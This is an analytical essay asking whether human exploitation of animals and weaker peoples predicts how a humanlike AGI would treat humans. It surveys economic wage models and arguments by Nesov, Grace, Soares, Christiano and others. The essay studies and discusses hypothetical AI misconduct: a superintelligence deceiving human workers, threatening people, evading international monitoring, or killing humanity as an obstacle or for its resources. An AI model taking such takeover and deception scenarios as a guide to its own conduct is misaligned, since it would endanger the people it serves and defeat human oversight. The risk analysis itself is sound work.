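# Whether exploitation driven by material need predicts how a humanlike AGI would treat humans

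## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do, including inventing new technology. A superintelligence does such work far better than any person. Writers on AI risk ask how such systems would treat people once they held more power than people do, and some look for the answer in how humans have used their power over animals and weaker humans. That record is bad, but how well it predicts an AGI's conduct depends on why people did the harm. If they did most of it because they wanted food, labor and land, and an AGI would want nothing comparable from humans, the record is a much poorer guide than it looks.

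The comparison is strongest for a humanlike AGI, meaning one whose motives resemble human motives. Engineers could build one by copying how the brain learns, along with the drives that steer its learning. A system could also pick up its motives from human behavior, as large language models (programs that learn to predict text) may do to some degree when they train on human writing.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has spent years on the brain-copying route. He divides the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and one that steers the first, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. The steering subsystem contains the innate drives, which are built-in sources of reward. Byrnes's examples in *Social drives 1* (2025) are that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good, and he counts dozens more. The drives behind compassion are part of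 the same subsystem. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (2022), he suggests that engineers work out how the social drives operate and install them in an AGI, preferably without the ones behind schadenfreude, rage and lust for power.

Byrnes also explains when human behavior is evidence about such a machine. If an AGI fell within the range of human variation in every respect, we could apply what we know about human behavior to it directly, without a theory. He doesn't expect such an AGI. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, its copy of the human drives would be incomplete, and it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a skull could hold. To predict how an AGI outside the human range would behave, we would need to know how drives and experience combine to produce moral conduct, and Byrnes says the textbook on that subject hasn't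 been written. We therefore can't estimate the odds of mistreatment directly from the human record, but we can use the record to find out what caused the harm and then ask whether the same causes would affect an AGI.

### The inference from the human record

*Planet of the Apps*, the Financial Times' 2016 review of Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, asks whether computers will treat people tomorrow as people treat chickens today. In a line on the quotation site Quotewise, Harari advises anyone curious about how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat humans to look at how humans treat "their less intelligent animal cousins". He grants that the analogy is imperfect but defends it as the best one people can observe rather than imagine.

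The inference starts from the premise that humans have compassion but still abuse weaker beings on an enormous scale. Compassion of the human kind and strength therefore does not reliably protect the weak from the strong. An AGI with the same motives would be stronger than humans, so humans should expect it to abuse them. Even an AGI as decent as the average person who loves dogs and eats pork would fit this argument.

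In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a mechanism that would make the inference work. People keep deciding, mostly without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and the decision depends a good deal on which option feels better. He also worries that an AGI might never extend its sympathy to humans at all, and care about them as little as most people care about bacteria. This is a different problem because the AGI would need no reason to ignore humans, unlike a meat eater, who has a reason to shut out the pig.

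Another version of the argument concerns learned attitudes. *The existential risk of speciesist bias in AI* warns that people excuse the exploitation of other species by their lower intelligence, and that a superintelligence that adopted this standard would rank humans low. *The real AI nightmare* (2024), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, raises the related worry that an AI with its designers' values would be only as good as the designers, and that humanity's good has often come at the expense of other sentient beings. An attitude can persist after the need that produced it is gone, so this version is harder to answer by pointing out that an AGI would not eat meat.

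Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, treats human conduct toward other species as one of several partial models for how a superintelligence would treat humans. He has high confidence that a superior mind would put its own needs above human ones, but equally high confidence in a precautionary principle that would protect humans. He states that no empirical evidence supports any item on his list. Choosing the analogy with other species settles very little until someone explains why humans treated them badly.

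### Nesov's reply

The clearest attempt to do that is a 2025 comment by Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*. One participant had written that minds as humanlike as possible, but far ahead in technology and industry, would very probably wipe humans out, and that an AI which refrained would have to be "significantly nicer than us". Another objected that humans have spared most other species. The reply was that people have exterminated or enslaved other species as far as their power allowed, and spared mainly those that had nothing worth having or that they could not erase, and that even now "we still ordinarily destroy species purely as an accidental side effect" of other activities.

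In reply to that rejoinder, Nesov treated suffering and extinction separately. He argued that animals on factory farms suffer as a side effect of humans getting something valuable out of them, but "Humanity isn't going to be useful", so humans would not suffer in this way. On extinction, he argued that most species now in danger take an inconvenient amount of resources to preserve, while leaving humans alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources. Still, he gave humanity a "moderate chance" of escaping extinction and expected it to end up with a trivial share of the reachable universe.

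His essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) extends the point from animals to conquered peoples and the lower classes, whose bad treatment he also attributes to their usefulness. He explicitly sets the condition that the AIs must care about humans at least enough that letting them die out is not the obvious choice when saving them takes almost no resources. He compares this to how most people would not want an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses to perish if they could prevent it safely and with few resources. This report calls such a weak but nonzero preference small kindness, and Nesov thinks training on human text might plausibly produce it.

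Both sides of the exchange use the phrase "side effect", but they mean different things by it. A caged hen suffers as a side effect of somebody's use of the hen, while a frog species that dies out when a marsh dries up suffers a side effect of somebody's use of something else. Humanity's uselessness protects it from the first kind of harm but not the second. Against the second, Nesov has only his argument about the effort and resources needed to preserve a species. He counts the difficulty of noticing the damage as part of that effort, and a superintelligence would hardly overlook the human race. This rules out harm done through ignorance, but not harm that the stronger party knows about and causes anyway. A commenter under the essay raised this problem, objecting that it isn't enough to want an outcome if one doesn't want it enough to bring it about.

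### Five motives for harm

To keep the hen and the frog apart, it helps to sort harm by what the one who does it is after.

- Exploitation is harming a being in the course of getting something from it, such as its meat or its work. A farmer keeps hens in small cages for their eggs.
- Displacement is removing or killing a being to get the land or resources it occupies, with no use for the being itself. A builder clears a wood for houses, and the foxes in it leave or die.
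- Obstacle removal is killing or confining a being because it threatens or hinders one's purposes. A householder poisons the mice in the kitchen.
- Incidental harm is a side effect of doing something else, which the doer neither wants nor prevents. A driver on a summer night kills moths with the windshield.
- Gratuitous harm is harm for curiosity, sport, display or pleasure, with no material gain or almost none. A child pulls the legs off a spider to see what it will do.

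In these terms, the suffering of farm animals is exploitation because it happens in the course of getting something from the animals, even though Nesov calls it a side effect. The frog in the marsh is a displacement case if the farmer wanted the marsh for a field, and an incidental one if the water drained toward a well he had dug elsewhere.

Many real cases are mixed. A man who shoots a deer for the thrill and then eats the venison has two motives, and a rancher who shoots wolves is removing an obstacle so that he can keep exploiting cattle. Anyone estimating what share of harm "came from need" has to decide whether to count the killing of the wolves.

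Exploitation is the only kind of harm that requires the victim to be useful. A superintelligence that had no use for humans could still harm them because it wanted the land under their cities, saw them as a danger, or didn't bother to avoid them. It could also find them interesting and experiment on them, as humans do on laboratory animals.

### The argument from need

Nesov's reply from need can be reduced to three premises. A material need here means a want for food, labor, land, energy or materials.

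1. Most of the harm that humans have done to animals and to weaker people served a material need.
2. An AGI would have no comparable need that it could meet by harming humans.
3. Where no such need exists, little harm follows.

If all three premises hold, the human record gives little reason to expect great harm from a humanlike AGI. Nesov would attach his condition about small kindness to premise 3.

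Premise 1 is a claim about the past, so we can assess it using counts of harm sorted by purpose and histories of what conquerors and masters wanted from the people they mistreated. It is hard to choose what to count, though. The participant Nesov was answering noted that most animal life by weight now lives more miserably than ever before, that the same is true of mammals and birds by number, and that insects outnumber everything else. Farming would be the main source of harm in a count of individual mammals and birds. Land clearance might well be the main source in a count of lost species, and if insects were included, most of the harm could be incidental.

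Premise 2 is about what machines will want and what they will be able to make for themselves, so history cannot settle it. The relevant evidence is about the value of human work compared with machine work, the energy and matter that large-scale computing uses, and how current AI agents act when they run short of something they need. Nesov restricts his claim to technologically mature superintelligence. He places much of the remaining danger earlier, in a transitional period when AIs do not yet have an overwhelming advantage.

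Premise 3 is easy to confuse with premise 1, which concerns the share of harm that was driven by need, while premise 3 concerns how often harm occurs when there is no need. Even if need drives most harm, harm without need may still be common. For example, a hypothetical landowner might have 1,000 animals. He has a use for 900 and harms 800 of them. He has no use for the other 100 and harms 50 of them. Need then accounts for 800 of the 850 animals harmed, or 94 percent, yet he harmed half of the animals he had no use for. A count of slaughtered animals therefore cannot establish premise 3, however lopsided it is. Better evidence comes from cases in which a need ended or never existed, and from experiments that give people a chance to harm others for little or no gain.

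Some of that evidence could support the opposite conclusion. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* suggests that humanist values took hold because ordinary people had become economically and militarily valuable, and that full automation is now reversing those incentives. If so, being needed has protected people as well as exposing them to exploitation, and the loss of usefulness that reassures Nesov would be a reason for alarm.

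### Strict and broad need

A strict need is a want for what survival requires. A starving hunter who will die without meat has a strict need for it. In the broad sense, a need is any material want, including the want for meat of a rich diner who could eat lentils instead.

Premise 1 is doubtful on the strict reading, at least for recent centuries. People with plenty else to eat consume a great deal of meat, and planters who grew sugar with slave labor would not have starved without it. These cases also count against premise 3, because both involve large harm without strict need. Both premises are far more plausible on the broad reading, because nearly everything that people take from animals or subject peoples is something they materially want. Some wants are partly about display, as with a fur coat in a warm city, but most farming and forced labor clearly serves material wants.

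Premise 2 then becomes the problem. Someone who argues that people harmed animals because they needed meat, and that an AGI doesn't need to eat, is using the broad sense of "need" for humans and something close to the strict sense for the machine. If the broad sense applies to both, premise 2 requires that an AGI have no material want that harming humans would help satisfy, and an AGI would have material wants. Nesov's own essay describes AGIs as a "rival species" competing with humanity for a finite amount of matter.

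He denies that they would want anything from humans themselves, which excludes exploitation but leaves displacement possible. A commenter under the essay described a superintelligence that finds it most efficient to turn the whole biosphere into computing hardware, and that cares more about finishing soon than about the long-term survival of humans. Nesov answered that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence might restart humanity later, from genetic data and internet archives, once that was no longer inconvenient. He acknowledged that this would kill everyone now living.

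## Whether an AGI would have a use for human work

Nesov assumes that a superintelligence would have more efficient sources for anything it could get from humans. But some writers think people could sell their work even to a far more capable AGI. If they are right, humans might live on what they earned, or they might be treated like other useful animals, which is the outcome Nesov's argument was meant to rule out.

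### Trading with ants

In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that ants could do useful work for us. People often answer the suggestion that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them by saying that we don't trade with ants. This implies that ants have nothing we want and that we would simply take it if they had. Grace points out that ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks and spy on people. We can kill ants and take their dirt, but we can't force them to do this work. They could also leave our houses before we go to the trouble of killing them.

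Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants do one of these jobs, cleaning the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million eats 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, so she raises the daily wage to $5. She bases the colony's output on meat ants, which would move about 70 grams a day if they stripped a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot carcass in three weeks. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams. A colony could therefore clean the floor for around $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States. The figures are guesses, but Grace chose a job at which ants have unusually little advantage over people.

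In Grace's view, what prevents trade with ants is the lack of a common language. People have no way to explain a job to an ant or offer it payment, and ants may lack the concepts and the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AGI could talk to humans, so this barrier would not exist. Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and humans would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She doubts only that this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful.

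She adds that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to move out of the way. That is true, but the payment can't exceed the cost of removing the creature by force, which might be low for a superintelligence.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that humans already communicate with many useful animals, some of which understand payment and exchange, yet we own them rather than trade with them. If their behavior doesn't suit us, we breed animals whose behavior does. Lassie's trainer may earn millions, but Lassie gets only treats and affection. Gwern's example of an animal that would not cooperate is the Syrian wild ass, which people drove to extinction after they found that horses were better mounts. A chimpanzee is cleverer than a horse or an ass, but Gwern doubts that it could sell any service worth the $20,000 or more a year it would cost to keep, even ignoring the risk that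 it attacks someone.

Other readers answered that owners do make small bargains with pets, such as a treat for not barking at the doorbell, and would make more if they could explain what they wanted. But the owner sets the terms, and the dog can't offer its services to anyone else. I therefore hesitate to infer from the ant example that an AGI able to talk to us would pay us for our work. Communication makes a weaker party more useful, but the stronger party can use it to give orders as easily as to make offers.

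### Comparative advantage and its limits

The economic case for trade between unequal parties rests on comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example measured in joules. A person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI uses less energy for both, but it could make four hamburgers with the energy it needs for one video, while the person could make only one. If the person trades a video to the AI for two hamburgers, she gets them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets its video for 10 joules instead of 20.

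The same figures show that the principle guarantees little. The AI will never pay more than 20 joules' worth of goods for a video, because it can make one itself with 20 joules. If the person has to buy the 10,000 joules she spends on each video, her pay will cover at most 0.2% of that energy. And if the AI could take those 10,000 joules from her, it could make 500 videos, whereas buying her video saves it 10 joules.

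Ricardo's principle compares trade with no trade, and assumes that both sides keep their own resources either way, so it doesn't cover robbery. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this objection, arguing that a party that can force others to produce what it wants, or take what they have, doesn't need to compensate them. The title refers to the fall in horse numbers after engines arrived, which comparative advantage did not prevent.

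Even without robbery, humans may gain too little from trade with an AGI to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a radiologist who keeps the cases that need judgment because the computing power an AI would use on them could diagnose thousands of other scans. It adds that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide their gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the market price of labor may not buy people as much as they want. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic, arguing that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can raise their own productivity by specializing and trading with them. When a reader objected that this guaranteed work but not enough to eat, the author agreed.

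### When the field is worth more than the worker

Human workers need food, and growing it takes land and sunlight that could serve another purpose. The world has roughly 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. If a solar farm averages 10 watts per square meter of ground over the year, after allowing for nights, clouds and the gaps between panels, that much land would yield 20 kilowatts of electricity. A person runs on about 100 watts, so the land could supply machines with about 200 times as much power as it supplies to the person it feeds.

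How much mental work machines could do with that power depends on how efficient their chips are. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. If chips perform 10¹⁵ operations per second for each kilowatt, which is about the level of recent AI hardware, the field could run two brains' worth of computing on the low estimate and a fiftieth of a brain on the high one. Machines can also work all 168 hours of the week, compared with perhaps 40 for a person. On the low estimate, the field would already support about eight times as much mental work by powering machines as by feeding a person. On the high estimate, it would support about a twelfth as much, and chips would have to become 12 times more efficient to match the person. This leaves out the cost of the panels and chips, and it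 assumes software that uses each operation as well as a brain does. The uncertainty is enormous, but the comparison shifts toward machines as hardware improves, because people still need the same amount of food.

Suppose a field grows the food for one person, who can earn at most $50 a day. If the owner can instead make $200 a day after costs by using the field for machines, the owner won't grow her food for less than $200, which she can't pay. She may still have a job, but her wage no longer covers her living costs.

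If she owns the field, the same change makes her richer, since she can collect the $200 herself. Her safety then depends on whether the AGI, or whoever controls it, respects her title to the land. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* raises this problem for the whole planet. Humans might offer to work in exchange for sunlight, but comparative advantage doesn't imply that they could produce more with that sunlight than a superintelligence could. He draws a parallel with Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on.

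### Economic models of wages after AGI

Economists have begun to model what people would earn for their work once machines could do all of it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises exponentially. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the whole economy's output. As long as labor is scarce, people do only the tasks machines can't, and they earn more than an equal amount of capital would.

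This scarcity ends when the share of tasks open to machines passes K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. There are then too few exclusively human tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do the same work as machines, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital. Korinek and Suh consider a case with ten units of capital for every unit of labor, where the threshold is 10/11 of all tasks. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks, then fall by some 85 percent once that share passes about 83 percent. Automation could therefore raise workers' pay for years without any warning of the drop.

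In the simulations, people can also save and build more capital, which raises wages again. The outcome depends on whether capital grows faster than automation takes over the remaining tasks.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines can take over | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
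| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share early on, with a long tail left for humans | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4 on the model's scale. After the collapse it is 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds, while in the baseline AGI scenario the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. They don't set a subsistence level, so we can't tell from the model whether 0.5 is enough to live on.

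Wages fare worse when the model includes an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land, minerals or, ultimately, matter. If this input receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Even an endless supply of tasks that only humans can do no longer protects wages, because the fixed input limits how much capital people find worth accumulating. In a talk on *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek concludes that the economy could run perfectly well without humans.

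Restrepo reaches a milder result. His paper assumes that machines can do any kind of work for some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, and his examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics. Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

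Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing, H is human labor measured by the computing needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker then earns the value of the computing she saves. If the computing needed to replace a nurse could otherwise produce $300 worth of goods a day, the nurse earns $300 a day, however good the machine nurses are. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading this as a formal version of the case for trading with ants: even a very capable AGI has better uses for its time than doing everything itself.

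Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce there what they produced before, so in an efficient market they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much. Labor's share of income would still shrink toward zero. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computing capacity and puts its possible long-run capacity at 10⁵⁴. Eight billion human brains perform between about 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. On these figures, human brains had at least 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers in 2023, so the first AGIs might find a good deal of use for people. In the long run, brains would provide less than one part in 10²⁵ of total computing capacity, and Restrepo concludes that nobody would miss their work.

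Two later papers dispute this conclusion. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to include physical work that is very expensive to automate. If computing eventually stops growing, a high but finite cost of automation can keep people employed. If computing grows forever, human labor persists only if machines can't do some essential physical task at any cost, which is hard to believe of a superintelligence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contends that the economy would still need humans, because unchecked AI work would produce goods that only appear valuable. People would therefore specialize in deciding what to produce, verifying the results and accepting liability for them. That is plausible for an economy run for human benefit, but an AGI pursuing its own ends wouldn't need a human to certify that people were satisfied.

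Restrepo acknowledges another weakness in his guarantee on wages, which assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI needs farmland, and if it has to compete with machines for that land, its workers may not be able to keep working as before. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and notes that people own these resources as well as their labor.

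Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, builds his case on such resources. His production function is

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ

with labor L, capital K, land W and technology A, and with exponents that add up to 1. AGIs count as labor because Barnett assumes that they can replace people in every job, including physical ones. Competition sets the wage at the output that one more worker adds. If AGIs and capital multiply together while land stays fixed, each additional worker has less land to work with. With c = 0.1, for instance, multiplying both labor and capital by 1,000 cuts the wage in half, and multiplying them by a million cuts it to a quarter, unless better technology makes up the difference.

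Technology might well keep wages above subsistence for a long time, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett argues that it can't do so forever, since productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, workers died and the survivors' wages recovered. AGIs would prevent that recovery, because they could keep working for a wage that covered their electricity but was too low to feed a human. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

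I find Barnett's argument about the long run more convincing than Restrepo's, since chips and people both need energy and space. The timing is much more doubtful. Barnett admits that his odds are guesses, and he expects innovation to support wages for many years.

None of these writers concludes that people must starve. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that most people will become vastly better off as wages collapse, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. They published this on the blog of their company, Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automating work. Korinek and Suh likewise assume that the same household supplies the labor and owns the capital, so it gains from the machines that lower its wages. In all of these models, AGI is equipment that someone owns and that obeys property law. Barnett mentions that humans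 could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case they could not count on wages to support them. The models can be used to estimate what an AGI would lose if humans stopped working, but they exclude by assumption the possibility that it takes what humans own.

### Useful and badly treated

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would almost never find humans the most efficient way to get what it wanted. Both expect superintelligence to be lethal unless its makers solve problems that nobody has yet solved. Their example is an AI that wants symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and humans make many car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the atoms in people and factories into far more symmetrical things. For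 the same reason, they don't expect an AI devoted to truth or beauty to preserve us.

They next suppose that the AI has a peculiar idea of symmetry by which humans rank very highly. It would still have little reason to leave the present population free and healthy, because it could get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person alive, or engineering even more symmetrical ones, and storing the results using as few resources as possible.

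Farmers have treated chickens in much this way. People have no more efficient way to make eggs than using hens, and companies that cared mainly about the number of eggs kept the hens in miserable conditions because that was cheapest. Farmers also bred hens to lay faster, and bred meat chickens whose breasts can grow so large that the birds can't walk. Cattle farmers don't let their animals choose their mates, since breeding affects future profits. The animals' usefulness isn't permanent, however. Start-ups are trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there would be many fewer cows if they succeeded.

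Some people press farms to treat chickens better because they care about chickens as well as cheap eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that, even if humans were useful to an AI, it would likewise have to care about them at least a little to keep them alive and well. Nesov's condition of small kindness is much the same.

The comparison with hens is weaker for skilled work, because a hen lays eggs without having to agree to it, while an unhappy engineer can do bad work on purpose and hide it. An AGI that depended on engineers would have a selfish reason to keep them reasonably content, though it might do so by deceiving them, and it would soon do engineering better itself. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that can rearrange matter almost at will, but an earlier, weaker system would have to make do with existing workers.

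In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), a book extract on Live Science, the biophysicist Gregory Stock sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of humans, because they make such good servants. He imagines a fairly dim AI planning to put humans to work for it. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earth minerals (a job too messy for robots), and install monitors everywhere, while persuading them that the plan was their own idea. Stock points out that people already do all of this cheaply, often at the expense of their families and friends.

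He is right that AI systems currently depend on human labor, and some AI agents hire people to run errands. But people build data centers today because other people pay them, and no AI has to pay for their food. An AGI that controlled the economy would have to weigh what workers consume against what they produce, as in the example of the field. Mining is also too messy for today's robots, but that will change once someone builds better ones.

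Stock describes how the arrangement could end, though he doesn't expect it to. A superintelligence that had tired of humans would wait 100 years while they mass-produced intelligent robots and trained them to do everything that people now do. Then it would switch itself off without warning. With no power, water or transport, 95 percent of people would die within months. The machines would later restart and hunt down the survivors. The robots could by then run the factories, so the superintelligence could kill its human servants without losing the work it had kept them for.

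## What it would cost an AGI to leave humans alone

An AGI with no use for human work might still want Earth's metals, water, sunlight and room for machines. Taking these would displace people or harm them as a side effect. How likely an AGI is to do so depends on what it would give up by leaving people where they are, and on whether it would mind the loss.

### Soares's argument from indifference

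In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares thinks an AI that was indifferent to humans and all other sentient life would have several reasons to kill us. Many people expect such an AI to leave us alone, because they see no reason for it to go out of its way to kill us.

He begins with the energy an AI could get by burning living things, which it could use to think faster or launch its spacecraft sooner. He recalls, from a figure he has not rechecked for years, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square meter in a day. This is roughly right for land, where an average square meter holds about 7 kilograms of dry plant matter. Burning that would release about 120 megajoules, compared with about 17 from a day's sunlight.

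Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, even though the Sun offers vastly more, because it would collect any energy that was worth more than the effort of collecting it. Taking the Sun's energy would be enough to kill everyone. If the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures a star's whole output, Earth would freeze.

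Soares adds that an AI might want to remove humans as an obstacle. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously rival the first. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them all or making everything the AI builds able to withstand whatever they invent next.

Yudkowsky has calculated how much energy an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so the AI would lose that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who would like it. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but being rich doesn't make him pay for things he doesn't care about. If he gave $77 to people at random, he would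 run out of money after about two billion gifts, so this wouldn't help any particular person much.

Both arguments assume that the AI's concern for humans is exactly zero. Soares acknowledges this and treats the likelihood of such an AI as a separate question. He believes that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving all of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

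### Christiano's estimate of the price

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 percent, but he thought total indifference was one of the less likely causes.

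On his account, sparing humans would set an AGI back mainly by delaying its expansion. Machines that expanded as fast as they could would wreck the climate long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. If machines on Earth ran on fusion and used a tenth as much power as the planet absorbs from the Sun, their waste heat would warm Earth by roughly 6 or 7°C, even without added greenhouse gases. That much power is about 600 times what humanity uses now, and an industry that doubled every year would reach it in less than ten years.

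Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. The AI would permanently lose some resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep passing out of reach, perhaps one every few years out of several billion. In a month, it would lose about one part in 100 billion of what it could eventually have, which is within Christiano's range.

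The other gains are smaller still. The Sun takes about 50 millionths of a second to give off as much energy as the whole biosphere contains. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to precautions. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, added that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that the guards would use few resources compared with what the humans consume.

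Leaving humans alone would take so little of an AGI's resources that even a very weak preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano concludes that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why an AI would not care about humans even that much.

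Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He and Christiano largely agree about what that AI would do, but disagree about how likely anyone is to build it.

### A rule for when humans survive

A simple rule helps to show which disagreements matter. It is a simplification made for this text, and it leaves out a great deal. An AI spares humans if

V > R + T − C

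where V is the value it places on their survival, R is the resources it gains by not sparing them, T is the value of removing the threat they pose, and C is the cost of removing them. All four are fractions of everything the AI could ever control. V includes anything that others would pay the AI to keep humans alive, and it is negative if the AI wants them dead.

The first case is an AI with no rivals. R is one billionth, the upper end of Christiano's range. T is at most a trillionth, because it can't exceed the cost of guarding humans instead of killing them. C is zero, because an AI that took no precautions would kill people simply by building. Humans therefore survive if V is more than about one billionth. An AI that valued their survival at a millionth of everything would spare them, since that is about a thousand times the threshold.

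Now suppose that two equally strong AIs are racing for the same resources. The industry of each doubles every month, and they will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one of them holds back for a month to keep Earth livable, it ends up half as large as the other and gets a third of everything instead of half. R is therefore one sixth. Suppose also that humans might help the other side, which makes T 1 percent, and that killing them would tie up machines worth 0.1 percent. The AI then spares humans only if V is more than

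1/6 + 1/100 − 1/1,000 ≈ 0.176

or nearly 18 percent of everything. The AI that would have spared humans with a thousandfold margin now kills them, although it cares about them exactly as much as before. The figures for the race are invented, and a slower race would give a lower threshold, but it would take a very slow one to bring the threshold anywhere near a billionth.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by delaying for a month, but one that delayed alone could lose the war. If the two sides could make a binding agreement to slow down together, the loss would fall back to about a billionth, and a single AI that cared about humans could bear it for all the others. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the AIs might equally well divide the universe among themselves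 and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

Soares doesn't expect long wars, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. But after a quick victory, the AI would lose little by sparing humans. His pessimism therefore depends almost entirely on V being zero, or on the AI caring about something that only resembles humans.

Christiano's next exception is an AI that is still weak. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat, or find that it can't be sure of its safety while they are alive. T is much larger for such an AI than for a superintelligence with guards to spare, but C is larger too. An analysis in Scientific American found that each of several ways an AI might cause human extinction would be immensely challenging, and that none could happen by accident. In one, the AI evades international monitoring and arranges the production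 of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases. The analysis suggests that an AI would find killing everyone hardest when it had most to fear from them. It doesn't refute Christiano's point about the climate, because his AI has already won and has no monitors to evade.

An impatient AGI could also lose much more by sparing humans. The estimate of a billionth applies to an AI that cares as much about the distant future as about next week. If it valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4 percent of the total from a month's delay, which is four million times the earlier estimate. Plenty of people are at least that impatient, so this exception matters more for a humanlike AGI than for most others. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a slow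 takeover and would be more inclined to accept a deal with humans.

Christiano also acknowledges that an AI might dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center. In either case, the small amount of resources needed to leave humans alone would not protect them.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt, whose employer does AI safety research, considers a case in which AIs have taken effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He guesses that about 50 percent of the people then alive would die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and that humanity would have about a 25 percent chance of going extinct.

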